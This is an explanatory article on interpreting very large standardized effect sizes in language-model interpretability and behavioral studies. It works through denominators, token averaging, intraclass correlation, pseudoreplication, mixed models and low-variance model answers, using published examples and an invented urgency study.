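# Interpreting Very Large Effect Sizes in Interpretability and Behavioral AI Research

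## Standardized effect sizes and how AI research computes them

An effect size measures how far apart two groups are. If one group of patients averages seven hours of sleep a night and another averages eight, the effect is one hour. Many quantities have no unit as familiar as the hour. For these, researchers divide the difference between the group means by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread around their mean. The result is called a standardized effect size. The most common one is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. In research on people, a d of 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

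Research on language models often yields effect sizes several times larger. Some come from interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a model while it processes text, and others from behavioral research, which examines the text the model produces. Their meaning depends on what the researchers measured, what they counted as one observation and which standard deviation they divided by.

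### From prompts to a single number

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It converts each token of its input text, the prompt, into a list of numbers and then revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The list at one token and one layer is called an activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as three numbers fix a point in a room.

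Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. A course page from Northeastern University calls this the linear representation hypothesis and describes the projection that follows from it, which multiplies the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This reduces thousands of numbers to one, which stands for the strength of the concept. Researchers can obtain a direction by subtracting the average activation of one set of prompts from that of another (a difference-in-means direction). They can also train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a property from activations. Projecting and probing only read the model, while steering changes the activations along a direction as the model runs to see whether its output changes.

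As a running example, suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents urgency. They write 100 prompts that describe a task with a pressing deadline and 100 that describe a similar task without one, each 200 tokens long. The model has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each token yields 131,072 numbers, and the whole study yields about 5.2 billion.

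To get from there to one d, the researchers pick a layer, say the sixteenth. They average the 200 activations of each prompt, a step that also changes the standard deviation they will later divide by. They project each average onto an urgency direction, which they found beforehand in other prompts, because a direction fitted to the same prompts would exaggerate the difference. Each prompt now has one score, so the prompt is the unit of analysis, the thing that counts as one observation. Say that the urgent prompts average 6.0 and the others 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group. The gap of 2.4 divided by 1.2 gives d = 2.0. (These scores are invented, as are all later figures for this study.)

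Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, did much the same with real models. In neurofeedback, a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to raise it. The researchers instructed four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they averaged the activations over the sentence's tokens, passed the average through a probe for a property such as positive sentiment, and gave the model the probe's output as a score. The score rewarded a positive reading under one rule and a negative reading under another. They compared the probe's output on the last turn under the two rules, with one value per sentence and rule, for 256 sentences in two datasets and 245 in a third. All the values of d were below 0.5, and they concluded that the models had shown no reliable control over their own activations.

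### The formula and its standard error

For two groups with means x̄₁ and x̄₀, standard deviations s₁ and s₀, and n₁ and n₀ observations:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s

s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) ]

The denominator s is the pooled standard deviation, an average of the spread within each group. Differences in activations need to be standardized because the raw scale varies between layers. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), a study of how seven models represent time spans from one day to five hundred years, found that the overall size of activations grows by one to two orders of magnitude from the early layers to the late ones. A raw gap of 2.4 could therefore be very large at one layer and negligible at another.

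An estimate of d also carries sampling error, since another 100 prompts would give a somewhat different value. Aoki and colleagues used the standard formula for independent groups:

SE = √[ (n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀)) ]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d. In the hypothetical study, d = 2.0 has a standard error of 0.17 and an interval from 1.66 to 2.34. With the same 200 prompts, d = 5 would have a wider interval, from 4.44 to 5.56, because the second term of the standard error formula grows with d. In the neurofeedback experiment, with 256 sentences per rule, a d of 0.5 would have an interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.68.

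Every sentence in that experiment appeared under both feedback rules, so the authors used paired significance tests, but they calculated the standard error as if the two sets of scores were unrelated. If sentences that score high under one rule also tend to score high under the other, the published intervals are too wide. This error is conservative and does not undermine the conclusion that the effects were small. The authors ran 120 tests, half on probe outputs and half on the models' own reports, and 45 were still statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, because a few hundred observations can be enough to establish a small difference.

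### What a value of d implies about overlap

d can be converted to a more intuitive measure, the chance that a randomly chosen item from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls this the common language effect size, or probability of superiority. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, subtracting a random item in the lower group from one in the higher group gives a difference with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√2. This difference is positive with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

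The chance is 0.71 at d = 0.8, 0.92 at d = 2 and 0.9998 at d = 5. Of the 10,000 possible pairings of an urgent prompt with a neutral one in the hypothetical study, about 2,860 would be in the wrong order at d = 0.8, about 790 at d = 2 and about two at d = 5.

Beyond this point the groups barely overlap. Increasing the effect size from 5 to 10 changes the ordering of two pairs in ten thousand, so the groups in a paper that reports 10 are only slightly easier to tell apart than those in a paper that reports 5. The conversion from effect size to pair ordering also assumes that scores are normally distributed. When scores cluster at a few values, counting the pairs directly is safer than using the formula.

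### Cohen's labels

The labels small, medium and large, for d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, come from Cohen's 1988 book on statistical power in the behavioral sciences. Researchers planning a study have to guess the effect size in order to choose a sample size, and they could use these values when they had no better guess. Lakens calls the values arbitrary and accepts them only for findings so new that there are no related results to compare them with. An effect below the threshold for small can still be important. A treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

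AI researchers have applied effect-size labels such as "medium" and "very large" to activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features. These are directions that an auxiliary network learns, without labels, by reconstructing activations from a few active parts. The researchers inserted three tokens associated with a feature into ordinary 64-token texts and measured how much more active the feature became. The average effect exceeded 0.5, which they called medium, in all fourteen configurations, and 1.0, which they called very large, in six. The cut-offs vary between papers. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sets the cut-off for a large effect at 0.7, and *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) sets the cut-off for a very large one at 1.2.

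A more serious problem is that the labels are meant for a certain kind of spread. In psychology, the standard deviation usually reflects how much people differ, which an experimenter has limited power to change. In an activation study, it reflects how much the prompts differ, and the experimenter wrote the prompts. If all 200 prompts in the hypothetical study described the same office task in nearly the same words, the standard deviation might fall from 1.2 to 0.4. With the same gap of 2.4, d would rise from 2 to 6 without any change in the model.

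### The denominator is a choice

The same data can give different standardized effect sizes, depending on which standard deviation is used to divide the difference in means. Lakens gives an example in which ten ratings of one film average 8.7 and ten ratings of another average 7.7. If the ratings came from twenty different people, dividing by the pooled standard deviation gives 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, one can instead divide by the standard deviation of the ten differences between each person's two ratings, which gives 1.50.

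This second calculation is a natural choice for prompt experiments because researchers often write prompts in matched pairs that differ by a few words. For groups with equal spread, the paired value equals d/√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the members of a pair. If r were 0.9 in the hypothetical study, d = 2.0 would become about 4.5. The paired value is useful for planning a sample size. It describes how consistent the shift is from pair to pair, so it can be larger even though the separation between the two groups of prompts hasn't changed.

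When the two conditions have unequal spread, researchers must also choose which standard deviation to divide by. Suppose the urgent scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 and the neutral ones 0.5. The gap of 2.4 would give an effect size of 1.2 with the urgent standard deviation, 4.8 with the neutral one, and about 1.6 with the pooled value. Lakens recommends Glass's Δ in such cases, which uses the standard deviation of the control condition alone. This is sensible when the control scores show ordinary variation but risky when they hardly vary, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation can produce a very large effect size.

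Another option is to combine both groups and take the standard deviation of the whole set. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) introduced the best-known example, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words based on which other words appear near them in text. To compare flowers with insects, the test scores each name by how much closer it lies to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. It then divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores together.

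This denominator contains part of the effect. As two groups move apart, the spread of the combined set grows with them. For groups of equal size, the combined variance is the variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap, which gives

D = d / √(1 + d²/4)  and, in the other direction,  d = D / √(1 − D²/4)

where D is the effect size on the combined scale and d the one on the within-group scale. However large d becomes, D cannot pass 2. The formulas give these equivalents for normal groups of equal size and spread:

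| Within-group d | Chance that the higher group's item is higher | Same difference on the combined scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 1.86 |
| 10 | more than 0.9999 | 1.96 |

The two scales give nearly the same value for small effects, so it hardly matters which one the neurofeedback experiment used for those. They diverge as effects get larger, and a value of 1.86 on the combined scale corresponds to about 5.1 on the within-group scale.

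An earlier version of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), mentioned the maximum of 2.0 in a footnote. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues later proved this maximum in *Semantics Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) and showed that the effect size reaches it only when all the words within each set have identical scores. They conclude that reducing the variation within the sets raises the effect size even if the sets were already perfectly separable. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that with a single word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, whatever the words, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them.

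Caliskan and colleagues also reported the WEAT results beside results from people. For the association of male names with careers and female names with family, the effect size was 1.81 in the embeddings and 0.72 in an online test of about 39,000 people. They warned against comparing the numbers directly because the "subjects" in their test are words, in this case eight male and eight female names. The spread among sixteen names has no fixed relation to the spread among thousands of people, so the two effect sizes don't show that the embeddings are two and a half times as biased. Converting 1.81 to its within-group equivalent of about 4.3 would not make the numbers comparable.

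When a paper gives no formula, a reader can sometimes work out the denominator from the other results. In a 2026 forum post, an amateur researcher described a search for a "fear direction" in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 12 layers. The researcher wrote 40 pairs of situations without emotional words, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop and standing at the edge of a meadow, and held out ten pairs for testing. The researcher then computed the difference-in-means direction at each layer. Across the layers, d ranged from 1.50 to 1.86, which the post compared with Cohen's 0.8. In the test pairs, every fear prompt scored higher than every calm prompt at every layer.

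These two results are unlikely to occur together if d is on the within-group scale. Two normal groups of ten would separate completely only about 2 times in 100 at a d of 1.50, and about 6 times in 100 at 1.86. If d is on the combined scale, those values correspond to within-group values of about 2.3 and 5.1, and complete separation would occur about 16 times in 100 at the weakest layer and almost always at the strongest. The values also climb close to 2 and stop there, as expected on the combined scale. The author probably divided by the standard deviation of all the prompts together, though groups of ten need not be normal and only the published code could confirm this. If so, the comparison with 0.8 made the separation look weaker than it was.

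The post also reports that d fell after the seventh layer, even though the calm and fear prompts were not converging. The author traced the fall to a spread that grew faster than the gap between them. Despite the strong separation, the author could not confirm that steering GPT-2 along the direction had any coherent effect on its behavior. A weak push turned an answer about a roommate's private messages toward romantic betrayal, and stronger pushes produced repetitive loops.

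### Why a large value may be right

Some very large effects should be taken at face value. A language model with fixed weights computes essentially the same activations each time it gets the same prompt, so there is almost none of the measurement noise that widens the spread in human studies. Researchers can also write two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, but they can't find two people who do.

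Some differences between texts are also very large, and language is the clearest example. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), probes identified which of five languages a text was in with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding, in all six models tested. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) found that language identity was strongly recoverable throughout Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. This held in experiments on Portuguese and Spanish, which are closely related, and in a test with more than 200 languages.

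High accuracy of this kind practically guarantees a high d. If two groups are normally distributed with equal size and spread, the best cut-off classifies a share Φ(d/2) of the items correctly. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a d of about 2.6, and 99% to about 4.7. The conversion is only a rough guide for the studies of language, which involve more than two classes, but it shows why probes that work well routinely produce d values that would be very surprising in psychology.

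These arguments show that a large d can accurately describe a set of prompts, but they give less support to claims about prompts in general. When the model adds no noise, nearly all the spread comes from the researchers' choice of texts. Choosing more similar texts makes d larger but narrows the range of texts it describes.

### Three separate faults

When a large effect does mislead, it helps to ask which of three things has gone wrong, because the remedies differ.

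The estimate may be biased upward, meaning that it tends to exceed the value that new data would give. Small samples cause a slight upward bias. The usual correction, Hedges' g, multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₀) − 9), which lowers the hypothetical study's 2.00 to 1.99. Fitting the direction to the same prompts that supply the scores can inflate d far more. Researchers can detect a bias by measuring d again on fresh prompts, where it shrinks.

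An estimate can also be accurate but measure something other than what readers assume. The paired value of 4.5 in the hypothetical study would hold up on new prompts, but it measures how consistent the shift is, not how far apart the groups are. The d of 10.98 in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* can be misread in a similar way. Worked examples in the prompt raised the mean score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.525 to 0.866, but the score without examples barely varied, and the paper cautions against reading the d as a precise quantity. Collecting more data doesn't fix this problem, so researchers have to report the unit of analysis, the denominator and the raw difference.

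Finally, the researchers may compare a sound estimate with the wrong baseline. A d of 2.0 for urgency is large compared with zero or Cohen's 0.8. But if urgent prompts simply contain more exclamation marks, a direction for punctuation might also reach 2.0, as might the same analysis in a network with random weights. The d of 2.0 would then be correct and reproducible, but it would not be evidence that the model represents urgency.

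## Averaging over tokens and repeated trials

In the hypothetical urgency study, the researchers averaged each prompt's 200 token activations and projected the average onto the urgency direction. Projecting each token first and then averaging would give the same score, because projection is linear. Token scores vary far more than prompt averages, since a comma and the word "immediately" can have very different scores. Computing d from single tokens would therefore give a much smaller value, because the same gap of 2.4 would be divided by a much larger standard deviation.

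### From one token to a whole prompt

Suppose the mean scores of the two conditions differ by 2.4, and the token scores in each condition have a standard deviation σ of 8. The effect size for single tokens, d₁, is then 2.4/8 = 0.3. The effect size for averages of k tokens from one prompt, dₖ, depends on how much averaging reduces the spread. This in turn depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same prompt, within a condition. ρ is 0 when tokens from the same prompt are no more alike than tokens from different prompts, and 1 when all the tokens in a prompt have the same score.

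The variance of a sum of k scores consists of k variances, each σ², and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Turning the sum into an average divides its variance by k²:

variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The gap between the conditions stays at 2.4, because averaging within prompts doesn't move a condition's mean. Dividing the gap by the square root of the new variance gives

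dₖ = d₁ × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

If the tokens are uncorrelated, this is d₁√k, which grows without limit. If they are positively correlated, dₖ approaches a ceiling of d₁/√ρ. The tokens of a prompt share a part of the variance equal to ρσ², and no amount of averaging can remove it. With d₁ = 0.3, the formula gives these values:

| Tokens averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
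| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 2.12 | 1.51 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 4.24 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 9.49 | 2.07 | 0.42 |
| Ceiling | none | 2.12 | 0.42 |

A weak effect at single tokens can become an effect of 4.2, 1.9 or 0.42 over 200 tokens, depending on the correlation ρ between tokens. The d of 2.0 in the urgency study would require a ρ of just under 0.02. Correlations this low are easy to overlook, but raising ρ from 0 to 0.02 cuts the averaged effect by more than half.

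Two labs can correctly report different effect sizes for the same model, prompts, layer and direction. If ρ is 0.02, a lab that averages the last ten tokens of each prompt will report 0.87, and one that averages all 200 will report 1.90. Neither estimate is biased, but they measure different quantities. The effect size d₁ describes how well one token separates the conditions, while d₂₀₀ describes how well a whole prompt does. A random token from an urgent prompt outscores a random token from a neutral one 58% of the time, compared with 91% for whole prompts.

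The formula assumes that every token carries the same difference, which is often untrue. Models like Llama process text from left to right, so activations before the deadline phrase can't reflect it. Suppose the phrase comes halfway through each urgent prompt and only the last 100 tokens differ by 2.4. With ρ = 0.02, averaging those 100 gives a d of 1.74. Averaging all 200 gives only 0.95, because including the earlier tokens halves the average difference but hardly reduces the spread.

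The formula also treats all pairs of tokens as equally correlated. When they are not, it still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. But neighboring tokens are probably more correlated than distant ones, so a ρ estimated from short excerpts may be too high for long prompts.

### The same pattern in experiments on people

Psychologists often measure a person many times under the same condition and analyze the average. Brand, Bradley and colleagues examined this practice in Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly generate artificial data. Estimated effect sizes rose greatly as they added trials or items. Correlations between trials made the increase smaller, as the formula predicts, but it remained substantial in some cases. They call the increase overestimation, which is fair if readers take d to describe a single response, but the larger value correctly describes the averages.

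Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, showed how large the rise can be in real data. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,020 people judged whether letter strings were words. Just before each string, another one flashed on the screen for 50 milliseconds. People recognized the 420 real words about 16 milliseconds faster when the flashed string closely resembled the word. Individual response times had a standard deviation of 182 milliseconds, so the effect on a single response was tiny, at d = 0.087. When Brysbaert and Stevens averaged each person's responses, d depended on the number of words:

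| Words per person | d from each person's averages |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.77 |
| 420 | 0.87 |

Averaging over all the people for each word instead gave 1.24.

As the number of words rises sixteenfold, from 20 to 320, d rises about fourfold, as it would for uncorrelated observations. The analysis compared each person with themselves, which canceled out differences between fast and slow people. Each person's observations still shared that person's susceptibility to the flashed string, but this varied between people with a standard deviation of only about 5 milliseconds. Dividing the 16-millisecond effect by that standard deviation gives a ceiling on d of about 3, far above what 420 words could reach.

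Averaging can also distort comparisons between studies. Brysbaert and Stevens analyzed a second experiment, with 40 people and 120 words, in which the flashed string was either the word itself or an unrelated one. Using the inverse of response time in both experiments, they found effect sizes for single responses of 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. When they used averages for each person, the effect sizes were 1.06 and 1.39. The second experiment's effect was about 2.4 times as large as the first's per response but only 1.3 times as large per person, partly because each person's average covered more words in the first experiment.

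In other cases, the ceiling on d is closer. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same relationship with two standard deviations, σ_b between people and σ_w within them. The spread of the averages is √(σ_b² + σ_w²/k), and ρ equals σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). In one attention experiment, a misleading cue slowed responses by 51 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 41 milliseconds between people and 151 within them. By this formula, d would be about 0.33 with one trial per person and could not exceed 1.24 with any number of trials. The full experiment, with hundreds of trials per person, reached a d of 1.2.

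*The Power of Replicated Measures to Increase Statistical Power* estimates from 15 studies that the typical correlation between repeated measurements in simple cognitive tasks is about 0.14. At this correlation, averaging can multiply d by at most 2.7. Twenty repetitions multiply it by 2.3 and fifty by 2.5, which fits the paper's finding that gains in statistical power level off past 20 to 50 repetitions. No single correlation would apply to language models in general, because the correlation between tokens depends on the texts, the layer and the direction.

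### When the average is the quantity of interest

Some quantities only make sense as a combination of measurements. Brand and colleagues give the examples of a test score and the P300, a brain response that researchers usually extract by averaging many recordings. Similarly, a company that wants to route urgent messages to its staff needs to know how well whole messages can be told apart, so the relevant d is 1.90, provided that the messages are about as long as the prompts. If the company wants a system that reacts as soon as one token suggests urgency, the relevant d is 0.3.

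Averaging over human trials largely removes noise, such as lapses of attention, whereas averaging over tokens removes differences that come from the words and their contexts. Anyone who claims that the model keeps track of urgency throughout a text has to account for those differences, which are not visible in an average.

Brand and colleagues see a greater problem in exploratory research, where the relationships between trials are poorly understood. An exam has a fixed set of questions and often a history of use, but researchers rarely have as good a basis for choosing whether to average over ten tokens or 200, and they may choose after seeing the results.

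The formula applies to behavioral experiments too. The GitHub user steveharoz published code for a simulated experiment with 81 subjects who each give 90 yes-or-no responses. The chance of a "yes" is 40% in one group and 50% in the other. These settings imply a d of about 0.2 for single responses and 1.9 for the subjects' totals. If the subjects were prompts and the responses were sampled answers from a language model, a difference of ten percentage points would look like a very large effect. (Models that give nearly the same answer every time raise a further problem, which a later section covers.)

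### Effect sizes that do not depend on the number of tokens

A mixed model is a regression that splits the variation in the data into separate sources. In the urgency study, a token's score would be the mean of its condition, plus an offset shared by all tokens of the prompt, plus a remainder specific to the token. With σ = 8 and ρ = 0.02, the offsets have a variance of 1.28 and the remainders 62.72. Brysbaert and Stevens calculate d by dividing the gap by the square root of the sum of all such variances. Here the sum is 64, so d is 2.4/8 = 0.3, however many tokens each prompt contains. They used this formula to get their value of 0.087 for the word experiment.

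Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, recommend replacing d with eta squared (η²), the share of the total variance that an effect explains. They argue that d suits mixed models poorly because an experiment's conditions can use different people but the same stimuli, and d has a different meaning in each case. For two groups of equal size, η² = d²/(d² + 4). They also introduce eta squared within (η²_w), which excludes stable differences between people. To compute it, researchers subtract each person's mean from that person's scores and then calculate the share of the remaining variance that the effect explains.

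They propose both measures partly to replace partial eta squared, which can look enormous because it compares an effect only with its own error term. In one of their invented datasets, an interaction between two factors has a partial eta squared of 0.48. Its η²_w is 0.256 if researchers first average two measurements per condition, and 0.152 if they fit a mixed model to the raw scores. The last value is the most useful for comparing studies because it doesn't rise systematically as researchers take more measurements.

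In the urgency study, the condition explains 2.2% of the variance among tokens and 47% of the variance among prompt averages. η²_w can't be used here, because each prompt belongs to only one condition, so subtracting its mean would remove the effect too. If the researchers had written the prompts in matched pairs, they could subtract each pair's mean instead. Reporting η² from the raw token scores would let two labs compare results even if they average over different numbers of tokens. But readers also need the prompt-level result, because the 2.2% figure alone doesn't show that whole prompts are easy to tell apart.

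### Counting tokens as independent observations

The choices of unit discussed so far change d itself. Pseudoreplication is a separate error that makes d look more certain than it is without changing its value. The urgency study has 20,000 tokens per condition but only 100 prompts. A researcher who enters the tokens into an ordinary t-test makes this error by treating them as 20,000 independent observations.

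The variance formula shows the cost. For n prompts of k tokens each, the mean of a condition has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (nk)

If the tokens were independent, this would be σ²/(nk). The extra factor, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of tokens by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would estimate the mean equally well. For the urgency study, with d₁ = 0.3:

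| ρ | Design effect | Effective tokens per condition | Approximate 95% interval for d₁ | False positives in an ordinary t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 4.98 | 4,016 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 199 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 84% |

The last column shows how often an ordinary t-test on the tokens would give a false positive at a nominal rate of 5%. Even at ρ = 0.02, more than a third of such tests would do so when no difference exists. Longer prompts make this worse, because the design effect grows with k. At ρ = 0.5, the 20,000 tokens carry about as much information as 199 independent ones, or two per prompt.

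Averaging each prompt's tokens into one score avoids this error, because the prompts then count as 100 observations. Averaging can make d much larger, but it doesn't add evidence. At ρ = 0.02, the gap between conditions is 13.4 standard errors whether we analyze prompt averages, where d is 1.90, or analyze the tokens correctly, where d is 0.3. An ordinary t-test on the tokens would give 30 standard errors.

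The same error can occur with parts of a model. Attention heads are components of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A few of them, called retrieval heads, help a model find a specific fact in a long text. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared the size of the query weights in retrieval heads and other heads in four open models. A head uses these weights to form its queries, the vectors it matches against earlier tokens. In LLaMA-2-7B, the 42 retrieval heads had larger query weights than the other 982 heads (d = 0.47), and a t-test that treated all heads as independent gave p = 0.000007.

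Heads in the same layer receive the same input, so Bayram also shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" among the heads within each layer 10,000 times and compared the observed difference with the shuffled ones. For LLaMA-2, this test gave p = 0.43. The size of d did not predict which effects would remain significant, since effects of almost the same size as LLaMA-2's did so in Qwen2.5-7B (d = −0.49, p = 0.0003) and OLMo-2-7B (d = 0.50, p = 0.0001).

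Bayram concludes that the LLaMA-2 effect was spurious and blames pseudoreplication, but the test does more than correct the sample size. Shuffling within layers preserves any differences between layers, so the test measures only whether retrieval heads stand out from other heads in the same layer. The LLaMA-2 difference could be real but reflect differences between layers, if retrieval heads tend to be in layers where all heads have larger weights. The result for the fourth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, also suggests that layers differ. Its d was only 0.07, yet its p-value was 0.9998, so nearly every shuffle produced at least as large a difference. That would be very unlikely if the layers were alike.

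### Measuring the correlation correctly

All these corrections depend on ρ, and researchers can get ρ badly wrong by measuring the variation within clusters at the wrong level. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) encountered this problem in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, where they studied how models respond to text with randomly replaced characters or dropped words. They used the intraclass correlation, with the model as the cluster, to measure how much of the variation in responses depended on which model was responding. To calculate it, they needed to know how much one model's response varies when the random corruption changes.

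Tao and colleagues held a single input fixed, changed the corruption, and measured how much the response to that input varied. They chose this variance because it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A model's score on a whole dataset also varies with the corruption, but this variation shrinks as the dataset grows, roughly with the square root of its size. They give figures of about 7% for 50 sentence pairs and 2.3% for 1,379. With a large enough dataset, the variation within models would nearly vanish, and almost any difference between models would seem to explain all the variation in scores.

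With this measure, the choice of model explained 14% of the variance when words were dropped and 60% when characters were replaced, across nine models that turn sentences into vectors. Across 18 language models that generate text, it explained 0.7% and 4.6%, respectively. The two groups had different response measures, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but in both groups the choice of model explained more of the variance when characters were replaced than when words were dropped.

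In the urgency study, the variance within prompts is 62.72 for single tokens but only 0.31 for averages of 200 tokens. A researcher who mistakenly used 0.31 would calculate a ρ of 0.80 instead of 0.02. The token-level ceiling would then appear to be 0.34, although the prompt averages had already reached 1.90.

### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

Researchers who want to keep the token scores can use clustered standard errors. For each condition, they subtract the condition's mean from every token score and add up the deviations within each prompt. They then square each prompt's total, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of tokens. The standard error is larger when a prompt's tokens deviate together, because deviations in unrelated directions largely cancel out. In the urgency study, the standard error of the 2.4 gap rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and the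 95% interval widens from 2.24–2.56 to 2.05–2.75.

This method doesn't require all pairs of tokens to be equally correlated, but it does require a fair number of clusters. With only a handful, the standard errors are usually too small. Related prompts should also be in the same cluster. If the researchers had produced their 100 urgent prompts by filling in ten templates, prompts from the same template would resemble each other, so it would be safer to cluster by template. However, ten clusters may be too few for the method to work well.

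A mixed model makes stronger assumptions about the data, but it estimates the variance between and within prompts, which a reader can use to calculate ρ and dₖ for any number of tokens. It can also handle two overlapping sources of variation, such as several models that all read the same prompts, where averaging alone can give badly wrong results.

DeBruine, in *What’s wrong with aggregating data?*, demonstrates this with a simulation in which no real effect exists. Twenty raters estimate the heights of 20 women born on odd-numbered days and 20 born on even-numbered days. By chance, the women in the odd group are 1.9 centimeters taller. When DeBruine averages the ratings for each woman and compares the two groups of women, p is 0.45. When she averages each rater's estimates for the two groups and compares the averages across raters, p is about 0.0000000004, which corresponds to a paired effect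 size of about 2.6. All the raters picked up the same accidental difference because they saw the same women, so it would reappear with new raters but not with new women. A mixed model that includes both raters and women as sources of variation again gives p = 0.45.

In an invented example from Brysbaert and Debeer, ten young and ten old people rate the attractiveness of ten faces. Averaging each person's ratings gives a d of 1.06 with p = 0.029, but most of the difference comes from one face, which the young people rate 4.8 and the old people 1.8. A mixed model that allows for variation among both people and faces gives p = 0.144. An analyst who gave twenty language models the same 40 prompts and treated the models as the observations could be misled in the same way, perhaps by a single unusual prompt.

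## Behavioral experiments in which the model's answers hardly vary

In behavioral experiments, the standard deviation can be tiny even before researchers average any results. Researchers often ask a model the same question hundreds of times, and the model may give nearly the same answer every time. Cohen's d divides the difference between conditions by the standard deviation of the answers, so it grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, even if the difference stays the same.

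Suppose the researchers in the urgency study also give the model a five-item questionnaire about its willingness to take shortcuts. Each item is rated from 1 to 7, and the score is the average rating. The urgent wording raises the score by 0.2 points, a thirtieth of the scale's range. That gives a d of 0.2 if the scores have a standard deviation of 1, as they might among people, but a d of 4 if the standard deviation is 0.05. The model's standard deviation could be that small if it rated one item exactly one point higher whenever the prompt was urgent, rated three items the same way every time, and varied by one point on the fifth item in about one run in fifteen.

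A single question with whole-number answers can produce even larger values. Say that the model usually answers 4 to a neutral prompt and 5 to an urgent one, but a few stray answers in each condition go the other way:

| Stray answers per 1,000 | Difference between means | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 31.6 |
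| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | undefined |

When the number of strays falls from ten to one, the model's behavior hardly changes, but d triples. The estimate also becomes very unstable. If the true rate is one stray per 1,000 answers, a study with 1,000 answers per condition has a 14% chance of producing no strays in either condition, which would leave d undefined. One stray in total would give a d of about 45, and four would give about 22. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.5 because it assumes normally distributed scores.

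When the model gives the same answer every time within each condition, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. This happens both when the wording has no effect, as when the model always answers 4 in both conditions, and when the effect is perfectly consistent, as when it always answers 4 in one and 5 in the other. Readers need the raw answers to tell these cases apart.

### The "correct answer" effect and sampling temperature

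In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments with new participants. They could not analyze six of the studies because the model's answers had zero or near-zero variation. The questions concerned matters on which people disagree, such as politics and moral philosophy, but the model answered as if each had one right answer, which the researchers called the "correct answer" effect. In follow-up tests, one such answer did not change when they altered the demographic details in the prompt, and most of the others did not change when they reordered the options.

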